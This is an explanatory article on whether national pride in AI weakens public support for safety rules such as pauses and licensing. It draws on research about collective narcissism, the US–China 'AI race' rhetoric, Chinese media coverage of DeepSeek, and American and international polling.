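# National pride in AI and public willingness to accept safety restrictions

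## What does it mean to say that national pride weakens support for AI safety rules?

National pride in artificial intelligence (AI) is the satisfaction people feel when they see their country's AI achievements as reflecting well on them as members of the nation. Politicians, companies and news media appeal to this pride when they present AI as a national accomplishment. Governments are considering rules that would slow AI development or limit what AI systems may do. A common worry is that people who take pride in their country's AI will be less willing to accept such rules.

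A safety restriction is a rule that limits AI development or release for the sake of safety, and public debate mostly concerns three kinds. A pause temporarily halts the development of AI systems above some level of power. In March 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Licensing requires a company to get official approval before it builds or releases an advanced system. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a licensing agency to a US Senate committee in May 2023. A capability limit bans systems that can do certain things or that exceed a set level of power. Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing in March 2024 proposed, for example, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself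 without explicit human approval.

Pride could weaken support for some of these rules more than others. A pause stops a company from building the models its compatriots admire, perhaps while foreign companies continue, but a licensed company can keep building them.

### From a national achievement to a national loss

According to this argument, people who hear AI described as their nation's achievement come to value it as their own, much as they might value a win by the national football team. A restriction on AI then feels to them like a loss to the nation, so they oppose it.

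Any of the steps can fail. A person can read about a national AI breakthrough without feeling proud. She can also feel proud and still want the technology inspected, just as someone proud of the national airline may want strict checks on its aircraft. Theorists of international politics often assume that the middle step holds. Ward, writing on international status and national pride, notes that several prominent theories rest partly on the claim that a country's position in the world affects how its citizens feel about it.

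How people hear about the achievement probably matters too. An achievement frame presents AI as a national accomplishment to be proud of, with or without a rival, while a race frame presents it as a contest that one country will win. In the four studies of *Nationalism and Patriotism*, researchers prompted some participants to compare their country with other countries and the rest to compare it with its past. National pride was more strongly associated with rejection of foreign nations after the comparison with other countries. If the same holds for AI, pride learned from a race frame may make people warier of an international agreement than pride in the same achievement without the rival.

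Techno-nationalism, the view that a nation's technology is a measure and a source of its strength, standing and security, often underlies both frames. A person can hold this view without opposing regulation. New America, an American think tank, describes techno-nationalists as wanting security and intelligence agencies to lead technology policy, which is mainly a view about who should decide. Cheng (2026), in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, argues that the same nationalist feelings can lead people to reject foreign AI and support domestic AI. Such people might welcome a restriction on a foreign model but resent the same restriction on a domestic one, so a poll question about "AI rules" in general could miss the effect altogether.

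### Four attitudes that polls confuse

Survey results on national pride depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Smith and Kim (2005), in *National Pride in Comparative Perspective*, analysed surveys from more than 30 countries that used two sets of questions. One set asked people how proud they were of ten aspects of their country, including its "scientific and technological achievements". The other asked whether they agreed with five statements, for instance that their country is better than most others and that people should support it even when it is in the wrong. Smith and Kim call both national pride, but the five statements largely measure belief in national superiority. Scores on the two sets correlated only moderately, at 0.34 in 2003–04 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). People who scored high on the five statements tended to oppose international cooperation, while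 pride in specific achievements had little or no connection with such views.

Huddy and Del Ponte (2019), in *National Identity, Pride, and Chauvinism*, used the same five statements in ten European countries but labeled them national chauvinism. On scales from 0 to 1, moving from the lowest to the highest chauvinism was associated with a 0.29 increase in protectionism, holding pride and personal background constant. The corresponding figure for pride in achievements was 0.00. One of the five items in their protectionism scale is about whether international bodies should have the right to enforce solutions to problems such as pollution, which is similar in form to an international AI rule. But the five items are fairly weakly correlated, so the result may not hold for that item alone.

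Collective narcissism is the belief that one's nation is great, combined with resentment that others don't recognise it. *Narcissism of Science Denial* (Golec de Zavala, 2025) presented American respondents with a typical statement of this view: "I will never be satisfied until Americans get the recognition they deserve". Someone can think their country is the best in the world without caring whether foreigners agree, but a collective narcissist does care and takes criticism of the nation badly.

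Fear of falling behind, the worry that a rival country will lead in AI, doesn't require national pride, though commentators often report it as pride. People may be most afraid when they think little of their country's AI companies, and may hardly worry when they think those companies are far ahead. Pride and fear could therefore push opinion on a pause in opposite directions, and a question about whether the country must stay ahead of China doesn't separate them.

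### Evidence from coal, forests and the Green Deal

Psychologists have tested whether these attitudes relate differently to support for environmental restrictions, most thoroughly in Poland. *Cutting the forest down to save your face* (Cislak, Wojcik and Cichocka, 2018) reports three surveys that measured collective narcissism and national identification, meaning attachment to the nation, ties to compatriots and gladness at belonging. Researchers call identification "secure" after they remove its overlap with narcissism.

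In the first survey, 102 students rated statements in favour of state support for the coal industry. The other two surveys asked 189 students and a representative sample of 635 Polish internet users about logging in the Białowieża Forest. In 2017 the European Union's court ordered a halt to logging in the forest, part of which is a World Heritage site. The results below are standardised coefficients. Each is the difference in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in one attitude when the other attitude is held constant.

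| Survey | Policy | Collective narcissism | National identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 students | Subsidies for coal | 0.33 | 0.17 (not significant) |
| 189 students | Logging the forest | 0.22 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| 635 internet users | Logging the forest | 0.50 | −0.06 (not significant) |

Collective narcissists favoured the harmful policies, while secure identification made no detectable difference. The forest surveys also asked whether Poland's environment ministry had the right to decide entirely on its own. After the researchers controlled for those answers, narcissism was no longer linked to support for logging. Coal is a traditional source of Polish pride, and the researchers chose the forest as a case involving less pride, but they found the same pattern. Resentment of outside interference may therefore be enough to turn people against a restriction, even when they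 take no special pride in what it restricts.

In a later and larger study, *Secure and defensive forms of national identity and public support* (2023), Cislak, Wójcik and colleagues asked 1,134 Polish adults about the Green Deal, the European Union's plan to become climate-neutral. Support fell with collective narcissism (coefficient −0.41) and rose with national identification (+0.30).

The positive figure is easy to misread. On its own, identification had almost no correlation with support for the Green Deal (0.02), and narcissism had a negative one (−0.21). But the two attitudes correlated strongly with each other, at 0.69. The standardised coefficient for identification takes its own correlation with support, subtracts the part that runs through narcissism, and rescales the remainder:

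(0.02 − (−0.21 × 0.69)) ÷ (1 − 0.69²) ≈ 0.31

That matches the reported 0.30, allowing for rounding, and nearly all of it comes from the subtraction. Among people equally high in narcissism, those more attached to Poland were more favourable to the Green Deal, but among Poles overall, attachment barely predicted support. A patriotic campaign might well raise both narcissism and attachment. If the coefficients reflected cause and effect, raising each by one standard deviation would lower support slightly, by about 0.11.

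Golec de Zavala found a similar split over distrust of science in four surveys with 3,856 participants, which is relevant because the case for restricting AI relies heavily on expert warnings. After adjusting each for the other, national narcissism was associated with more distrust and national satisfaction with less. In the American sample, however, the link with satisfaction was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for education, politics and personality. Golec de Zavala also objects to measures of identification that combine satisfaction with how central the nation is to a person's sense of self. In a Polish sample, centrality was associated with slightly more distrust of science. Satisfaction is closer than centrality to national pride in AI, but it concerns the whole country, and people can be satisfied with their country without having a view on its AI.

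The evidence from comparisons between countries is weaker. In *National identity and environmentalism*, Cislak, Wojcik and colleagues (2024) compared 56 countries and found that those with higher average national narcissism had worse environmental performance. When they controlled for national wealth, the association halved and fell just short of statistical significance.

### How pride could lower support, and how it could raise it

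Pride might lower support for restrictions by making AI seem less dangerous. Someone who admires her country's engineers may hear a warning about their work as an insult to them. The findings on distrust of science are consistent with this explanation for collective narcissism, but it remains a conjecture for ordinary pride. Pride could also make restraint seem like a bigger sacrifice, since a pause would then mean losing some national standing as well as money and useful products.

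National pride may also lead people to see foreign rules as an attempt by other countries to hold theirs back. The evidence for this is better, though it is again about narcissism. *Brexit and Polexit*, by Cisłak, Pyrczak and colleagues, found that collective narcissism was associated with willingness to vote to leave the European Union, while national identification without the narcissistic part was not. An AI treaty could arouse the same suspicion. Telling national narcissists that the treaty protects them may not help much, since *A Small Price to Pay* links national narcissism to a preference for policies that guard the nation's image even when this harms compatriots' well-being.

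Pride could equally raise support for AI safety rules, for example by increasing trust in the country's own regulator. Huddy and Del Ponte argue that proud citizens tend to conform to national norms, and cite western European research linking greater pride to greater tax compliance. On this account, pride has no fixed effect on support for AI rules, because proud citizens would accept either licensing or an AI race if their government treated it as the national way of doing things.

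People may also want their country to be known as a responsible leader. Cislak and colleagues cite research in New Zealand, where almost 90% of people include care for the environment in their idea of the nation, and those who do tend to support government regulation of carbon emissions. Even collective narcissists might share this motive. In the 2023 study's second survey, 1,016 Poles said what share of a climate campaign's budget would have to go to promoting Poland abroad as a green country for them to support the campaign. Those higher in collective narcissism named larger shares. But according to the 2024 review, collective narcissists back image campaigns only when these cost little, and a real pause in AI development would cost a great deal.

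Finally, people who are confident in their country's position may feel that it can slow down without losing that position. No environmental study has examined this, but Huddy and Del Ponte describe Swiss research with a similar pattern, in which a strong national identity was associated with discriminatory attitudes to immigrants only among people who saw immigrants as a cultural threat. National pride might likewise not reduce support for AI restrictions among people who don't feel that their country's position is threatened.

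### What each kind of survey can show about cause

Most of the evidence above is correlational, so it shows only that people who hold one attitude tend to hold another. A third factor, such as political ideology, may produce both. The influence may also run the other way. For example, a Pole who dislikes the Green Deal for its cost may come to feel that Europe does not respect Poland. Researchers can adjust only for the alternatives they measured. Guessing at causes is risky even when a correlation is solid. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that those who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of its military use, the reverse of what the researchers expected. Fear of a rival's weapons is one possible explanation.

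A forced-choice question makes respondents pick one of two goals, such as safety or keeping the lead in AI. The answers can show which goal people would put first if they had to choose. They cannot show how many people oppose a safety rule, because someone who picks the lead may want both and may doubt that the two conflict. They also do not show whether people chose the lead out of pride, fear, or concern about jobs.

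In a survey experiment, randomly chosen groups read different texts, so researchers can attribute differences in the answers to the texts. *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* reports that reminding Chinese internet users of the AI competition with the United States, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, made them more willing to share personal data with private companies. This is good evidence that the reminders had an effect, but weaker evidence that nationalism explains it. The paper infers the role of nationalism from differences by gender and education, and news of sanctions can stir up pride, anger and fear at once. To isolate pride, an experimenter would need at least one text about a national achievement that doesn't mention a rival, and would have to measure pride and fear separately afterwards. Even with this design,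 the effect might fade within a week.

A conjoint experiment is a survey experiment in which people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random. One package might be a six-month pause that China also observes, and another might be a licensing scheme run by a domestic agency. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. If people are much more likely to choose a pause when China participates, then China's participation matters to them, but researchers cannot tell from the choices alone whether the reason is fear, fairness or pride. When respondents have to choose one of the two packages, they may also pick one they would vote against if they could.

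All these methods rely on candid answers. Preference falsification means misstating one's real view, in a survey or in public, because it seems risky or unwelcome. It can distort the measured link between pride and support as well as the overall levels of each. Respondents who fear the consequences of dissent may overstate both their pride in the nation's AI and their support for whatever AI rules the government has adopted. The two would then look connected even if they were unrelated in people's real views.

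## How do politicians, companies and news media turn AI into a national achievement?

American politicians and technology executives often present AI as a race that the United States must win, appealing mainly to fear of falling behind. Many add that safety rules would help China win. Chinese official media appeal mainly to pride, more often presenting AI as a collective accomplishment and a stage in the country's recovery from foreign domination.

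### How the race became an argument against regulation

American worry about an AI race dates largely from 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies used that worry. In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started a crash programme to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official decided it was a sales pitch. In 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate after a scandal over his company's handling of personal data, and warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

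Some people who believed in the AI race also supported regulation. President Biden's officials took the race very seriously, and from October 2022 they restricted China's access to advanced chips. Biden also signed an order in 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required companies to test powerful AI models before releasing them, invoked the AI race with China. A campaign website paid for by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the reason he gave was that it singled out the largest models rather than the riskiest uses.

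The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Scale AI had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, so it stood to gain from government spending on such a war. Wang's slogan didn't mention regulation, but others soon cited competition with China to argue against it. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the decision by saying that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

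That March, the largest AI companies sent the government their suggestions for a national AI plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article about the race argument, quotes several of these submissions. OpenAI warned that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that the many state AI bills risked "undermining America's leadership position". Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful systems quickly.

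In May Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Altman, who had suggested a licensing agency to senators two years earlier, now asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, also said she wanted to win against China. According to Abiri, both parties accept that the country is in a race, but Democrats tend to argue that well-designed rules would help it lead.

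The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation the same month, and supporters argued that without it the country would lose to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In July, however, the administration declared at the start of its AI Action Plan that the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance". The plan's proposals included removing regulatory barriers and discouraging states from regulating AI.

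### Companies ask for rules and the White House resists

In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress that pausing American AI development would only hand power to adversaries. On 12 September 2026 he asked the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump replied the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he said the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that some regulation was necessary but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that he called efforts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy" and said he was the only guardrail needed.

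Trump's remark combines satisfaction at being ahead with worry about losing the lead. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, expressed fear more plainly. He wanted "some guardrails", but said that losing the edge over China would threaten national security.

Sacks also used the race argument, among others. In June 2026, after leaving his White House post, he warned that the United States could lose a lead of six to nine months through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September he argued against licensing, saying that product liability, which lets people sue the maker of a harmful product, should discipline AI companies instead. But he also told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He seems to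 have objected more to government compulsion than to delay. He told CBS News that the alarm about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

The companies repeated their requests on 30 November. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes their proposals, which cover all three main kinds of safety restriction. Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block a model's training or release, and that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but their smaller competitors can't.

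That objection doesn't depend on China. An American who finds it convincing may oppose licensing because they distrust the big AI companies, without feeling national pride or fear of falling behind.

### Three assumptions behind the race argument

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. On this view, each month gained adds more to national security than oversight would, so countries should win first and write the rules afterwards. Abiri argues that the belief is sound only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers enough to matter, and getting ahead adds more security than hasty development takes away.

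Abiri argues that leads in AI don't last, citing Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from competing models. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. Abiri concludes that a country shouldn't trade lasting safety for an advantage that disappears within months.

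Sacks could use the same figures to argue that the country can't risk any delay. The disagreement is about how much a few months' lead matters. Some Biden officials feared that whoever first built human-level AI would gain permanent dominance, and if they were right, even a short lead could be decisive. If AI is more like electricity, which countries adopted over decades, a few months matter much less.

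Abiri's discussion of whether rules slow companies down relies partly on research into environmental regulation, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness. That comparison suits licensing better than a pause, because regulators can speed up approvals, while delay is the purpose of a pause. Amodei's proposed wait of two to three months could use up about a fifth to a half of the lead that Sacks described, if Chinese developers carried on at full speed. The actual loss would probably be smaller because companies could do other research while they waited, though they would face a new wait with each model.

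The assumption about security is the hardest to test. Abiri expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, to make biological weapons easier after that, and eventually to leave people with AI systems they can't control. Someone who thinks these dangers are remote, or thinks a hostile government with better AI would be worse, could accept everything else in the article and still want to race.

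### DeepSeek as everyone's success

China's leaders linked AI to national revival well before the country had a world-famous AI company. China's 2017 AI plan presented the technology as a way to achieve "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", according to an essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Rejuvenation is the Communist Party's term for restoring China to the position it held before foreign powers dominated it in the nineteenth century.

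In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best at what it said was a fraction of the training cost. Shares in the American chip company Nvidia fell sharply. In *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other*, Lupano (2025) studied how the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, covered the news. She collected 27 commentaries from its Chinese website, about 65,000 characters, and 15 articles from its Italian edition. She used software to find terms that were unusually common in the Chinese commentaries compared with a large sample of Chinese web pages, then read the articles closely.

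The most distinctive terms were "Chinese-style modernisation" and phrases about private business. The commentators praised private companies as contributors to a national project under the Party's leadership, and usually mentioned DeepSeek as one of several successful firms. One wrote that the "six little dragons" of Hangzhou, a group of technology companies that includes DeepSeek, had proved that China could break through foreign barriers on its own. In this achievement frame, the commentators credited the whole nation with the success and the Party with guiding it.

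Lupano found little sign that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was presented as a national hero. The commentaries and the Italian articles barely mention him, whereas European and American journalists wrote about him at length. But openDemocracy's *Understanding China’s pragmatic AI optimism*, an essay based partly on visits to Chinese technology companies, says that people in China see the founders of DeepSeek and Huawei, a telecommunications and chip company, as heroes who defend the country's pride. Both accounts may be right, because Lupano studied one newspaper's websites and not social media or popular entertainment. The state did honour Liang by inviting him to a meeting with President Xi Jinping in February 2025.

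The commentaries also present the United States as a rival, though mostly as an obstacle. Several criticise American technology restrictions as a policy of "small yard, high walls". One denies that China is competing for global technological dominance, which the Trump administration announced as its own goal five months later. The Italian edition is more combative and describes DeepSeek as shaking the "invincibility" of the American technology industry. The Asia Business Daily's *Humble about 'DeepSeek' Success in China?* reported a similar mixture in the *Global Times*, a newspaper affiliated with the *People's Daily*. The same *Global Times* article presented DeepSeek as evidence that American controls had failed and called for cooperation.

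### The memory of humiliation, and what the censors remove

Chinese pride in AI is accompanied by a fear of becoming weak again. The openDemocracy essay traces this fear to the "Century of Humiliation" that began with the Opium Wars, when China was slow to industrialise and foreign powers plundered it. Chinese schoolchildren learn the saying "backwardness brings on beatings". When the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, talked in 2025 of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, the essay compared his remark to the opium trade. People who understand AI through this history may resist a pause out of fear, even if they don't care whether China overtakes the United States.

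Foreign praise also helps turn AI into a national achievement. When the Chinese company ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, a video generator, in early 2026, a popular hashtag on Chinese social media described it as "praised to the skies overseas". The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reported this, along with examples of topics the authorities would rather people didn't discuss. Censors removed posts about self-driving car crashes after they attracted wide attention. State media ridiculed worries about taxi drivers' jobs by comparing them to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, but fears about jobs still reach the public. In 2024 a letter from taxi drivers in Wuhan, protesting that robotaxis had put their trade "on the brink of extinction", spread widely online.

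Chinese leaders also acknowledge that AI carries risks. Xi spoke of its "unprecedented risks and challenges" in April 2025 and has since warned against letting it "spiral out of control". The official message is roughly that the Party will manage the dangers. This could make people comfortable with government restrictions while discouraging them from demanding any that the government hasn't proposed.

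### What counts of newspaper articles show

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language newspapers and news websites in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to summarize the moral of each article, reduce it to a few keywords and classify the article's portrayal of AI as positive, negative or neutral. Human readers checked the keywords for 100 articles and found 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. Piper and Pearman counted an article as cautionary if any of its keywords were on a list of 13, which included "risk", "safety", "privacy" and "responsibility".

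North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to have a cautionary moral. The paper's regression coefficients also allow a direct comparison with China. For one wording of the instructions, they imply these shares of cautionary articles:

| Model that read the articles | North America | China |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 29% |

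The models disagree about how common caution is, but they agree on a gap of almost 20 points.

Piper and Pearman attribute much of the caution in North American coverage to a general habit of negative reporting. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, against 13–15% elsewhere, but 41% of North American articles on other subjects were also negative. Adjusting for tone shrank the 15.1-point gap to 5.0. Tone explains less of the difference for China than for the other regions. Adjusting for it removed nearly all of the difference between North America and the Middle East, but less than half of the difference between North America and China (the coefficient went from −0.78 to −0.43). Chinese articles carried fewer warnings even when their tone was similar.

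"Competitiveness" was also a less typical moral in North American articles than elsewhere. The framing of AI as a race may therefore be less dominant in American newspapers than in Washington's speeches and lobbying. But the articles end in September 2024, before DeepSeek's breakthrough and Wang's advertisement. The Chinese sample consists of the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, and the state-owned *China Daily*, both published in English and largely for foreigners. Keywords such as "security" and "trust" can also appear in positive articles.

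Other research suggests that Chinese official media are even less cautious about AI than those figures imply. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, reports that a 2024 study by Van Noort found consistent national pride and optimism in Chinese state-aligned media, and almost no discussion of risk. In the United States, by contrast, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that 37.3% of the articles in its sample covered social, economic or environmental risks from AI.

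These studies used different categories, so their results can't be combined into a percentage for pride and another for foreign threat in each country. Piper and Pearman coded neither, but their figures suggest that American newspaper readers see warnings about AI more often than readers of English-language Chinese newspapers. Many of those warnings concern bias, privacy or jobs rather than the dangers that a pause would address.

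Counting articles also can't show what readers believe. Edmund Cheng's study of Chinese social media comes closer because it examines what users write. Americans, at least, have not simply adopted their leaders' enthusiasm for AI. The openDemocracy essay cites a March 2026 NBC News poll, taken after years of talk about winning the AI race, in which registered voters viewed AI less favourably than any other listed topic except Iran and the Democratic Party.

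### Is China running the same race?

Transformer argues that the American story misdescribes what China wants. Transformer's main funder also pays for work on catastrophic risks, so the publication isn't neutral, but much of its evidence comes from Chinese policy documents. AI+, the Chinese government's most detailed AI strategy, is mainly about spreading practical AI through the economy, partly to cope with an ageing population, and mentions neither human-level AI nor superintelligence. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise control of the country's computing power, which a state project to build human-level AI would probably require. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that do say they want to build human-level AI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

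The reply to this criticism is that the competition is real even if the two countries have different goals. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes how China's leaders saw AI as a way to close the technological gap with the United States. In 2018 Xi told officials to "occupy the high ground" in critical AI technologies. The criticism therefore applies more to people who imagine a race to superintelligence than to Sacks, who has defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology rather than Chinese.

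China's rules are evidence against the claim that a country must choose between regulating AI and leading in it. Its developers have to submit models to regulators for assessment before release, and in the first half of 2025 the government issued as many national AI requirements as in the previous three years. However, many of these rules protect the Party's political control, and Beijing has also relaxed rules that might hold its companies back. Its final 2023 regulations on generative AI kept the security assessments and content controls but dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement. Abiri interprets this as a milder version of the American argument, though he acknowledges that Beijing deliberates in secret and outsiders have to infer its motives.

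## How many people want their country to lead in AI, and do they reject oversight?

Most Americans want their country to lead the world in AI, and most also want someone to monitor the most powerful systems for safety. RAND, an American research institute, surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports that 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports from the same survey that 78% rated monitoring and oversight at 6 or higher. These shares add up to 150%, so at least 50% of respondents, or about seven in ten of those who want to lead, must have given both a high rating.

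### Older people and Republicans care most about leading

In June 2026 Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked 3,488 American adults how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Pew's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% called this extremely or very important, about a third called it somewhat important, and 22% called it not too or not at all important.

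Most of the gap between RAND's 72% and Pew's 43% probably comes from their different answer scales. Someone who cared only mildly could give RAND a 6 and count towards the 72%, but might tell Pew that leading was "somewhat important" and not count towards the 43%. Adding Pew's "somewhat" group brings its figure to 77%. At the top of the scales, 37% gave leadership a 10 in RAND's survey, while 22% told Pew that it was extremely important. Enthusiasm may have faded in the 14 months or so between the surveys, but RAND asked about AI "development and use" and Pew only about development, so the two results can't establish a trend.

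Age divides Americans more than party does. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% told Pew that leading in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. More of the younger group (36%) said it was not too important or not important at all. The figures were 54% for Republicans and 34% for Democrats, counting people who lean towards each party. Men cared more than women (50% against 36%), and people with a bachelor's degree more than those without one (50% against 39%). RAND found similar patterns by age, sex and education.

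A single survey can't show whether young Americans will care more about their country leading in AI as they get older. If they don't, the race argument will appeal to fewer people over time.

### A wish to lead is not pride

Neither organisation asked about pride. A person may want her country to lead because she expects jobs, military security or a say over how the technology develops, without feeling that its AI reflects well on her. RAND labelled the top of its scale "critical to U.S. national interest", which prompts respondents to think about benefits to the country. A high score therefore indicates techno-nationalism more than pride. To measure pride, a pollster would have to ask something like the older survey question about scientific and technological achievements, but about AI.

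RAND measured fear of falling behind by asking how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI. The answers were distributed almost the same way as those about American leadership, with 38% giving a 10 and 72% giving at least a 6. But Sargent and colleagues report a correlation of 0.56 between the two ratings, which means that one accounts for about 31% of the variation in the other (0.56 squared). Many people who badly want the United States to lead are evidently not as worried about China leading, and vice versa.

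People who said they were more familiar with AI applications, such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars, rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND adjusted for sex, education and age. They were not significantly more or less worried about China. RAND concludes that many people want the United States to lead because they see opportunities in AI, and that worry about China reflects a broader rivalry with the country.

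This interpretation is plausible, but RAND didn't ask people for their reasons. Those who know American AI products best may want the opportunities or may be proud of the products. Worry about China also doesn't seem to determine which apps Americans use. RAND notes that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in the main American app stores in early 2025, and that a third of American adults said they used TikTok.

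### Do Americans think they are ahead?

People can be proud of their country's AI without thinking it leads, but pride in leading requires that belief. In June 2026, Donald Trump said, "We are leading China by a lot." Later that month, Pew found that only 12% of Americans said the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, while three times as many said China was more advanced.

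| Group | Leading is extremely or very important | US is ahead | About equal | China is ahead | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 12% | 18% | 36% | 33% |
| Men | 50% | 18% | 22% | 31% | 29% |
| Women | 36% | 7% | 14% | 41% | 37% |
| Republicans and leaners | 54% | 17% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Democrats and leaners | 34% | 9% | 16% | 43% | 32% |

On these figures, most people who want the United States to lead in AI can't be motivated by pride in being ahead, because they don't think it is ahead. Even if all of the 12% who put the United States ahead also considered leading extremely or very important, that would leave 31% of adults who consider it that important but don't think their country leads. They make up nearly three quarters of the 43% who want to lead this much. Among Republicans, the same calculation gives at least 37 of the 54 percentage points. These people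 may fear China or hope to catch up, and some may be proud of American AI anyway.

A different poll from the same month suggests almost the reverse. Public First, a London consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) reports that 51% of the Americans polled put the United States ahead and 24% put China ahead. Among Americans who named one of the two countries, 68% chose the United States, compared with 25% in Pew's poll.

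Part of the gap comes from the answer options. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) lists "about equally advanced" and "not sure". Wilkins's *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* reports that 25% answered "don't know" in Public First's poll. With the 51% and the 24%, that adds up to exactly 100%, so apparently nobody could answer that the countries were level. Pew's respondents who saw a tie would have had to pick a country or say they didn't know in Public First's poll.

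However, the answer options can't explain the whole gap. Suppose that the 18% who told Pew the countries were equal had all chosen the United States, and that 8 of the 33 points who were unsure had too, leaving 25% unsure as in Public First's poll. The American share would then be 38%, still 13 points short of 51%. The other 12 or 13 points would have to come from people who told Pew that China was ahead.

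Wording could account for much of this. Pew asked which country was "more advanced" in developing AI. Journalists describe Public First's question differently. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* refers to "AI capability and innovation", while *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) refers to the "dominant AI superpower". Someone who uses ChatGPT every day and knows that American companies are worth trillions might well call the United States dominant, but might also think China's technology is more advanced after reading about its robots and cheap models.

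The samples may also differ. Pew surveys a standing panel that represents all American adults. For another poll that year, Public First surveyed British adults anonymously online and weighted the answers by age, gender, region and social group (Walkden, 2026, *New Polling for Google UK*). If Public First used a similar method in the United States, its sample may have included too many people who are comfortable with technology.

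Even a sample made up only of chatbot users, only of men or only of Republicans would still have put China ahead. Among chatbot users in Pew's survey, 16% put the United States ahead and 36% put China ahead. Most of the remaining gap between the two surveys must come from the wording, or from something about Public First's sample that Pew's categories don't capture. Timing is a less likely explanation, since journalists reported Public First's results only a week before Pew began its survey. Either an eighth or half of Americans could reasonably be said to believe their country leads in AI, depending on what "lead" means to them.

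China came first in 11 of the 15 countries in the Public First poll when people were asked who leads in AI. The exceptions were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam. The 11, which Zhang and Johnson list in *AI becomes a top global concern*, range from Germany and Poland to Nigeria and Indonesia. The Next Web overstates the result when it writes of "a clear majority" in those countries, because fewer than half chose China in Canada (40%, against 27% for the United States) and Mexico (49%, against 36%).

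Respondents tended to trust models from their own country most, even when they thought another country led in AI. More than three quarters also wanted their data kept inside their own country. These preferences are perhaps the poll's closest measure of national attachment, although people may prefer domestic models for practical reasons such as privacy law.

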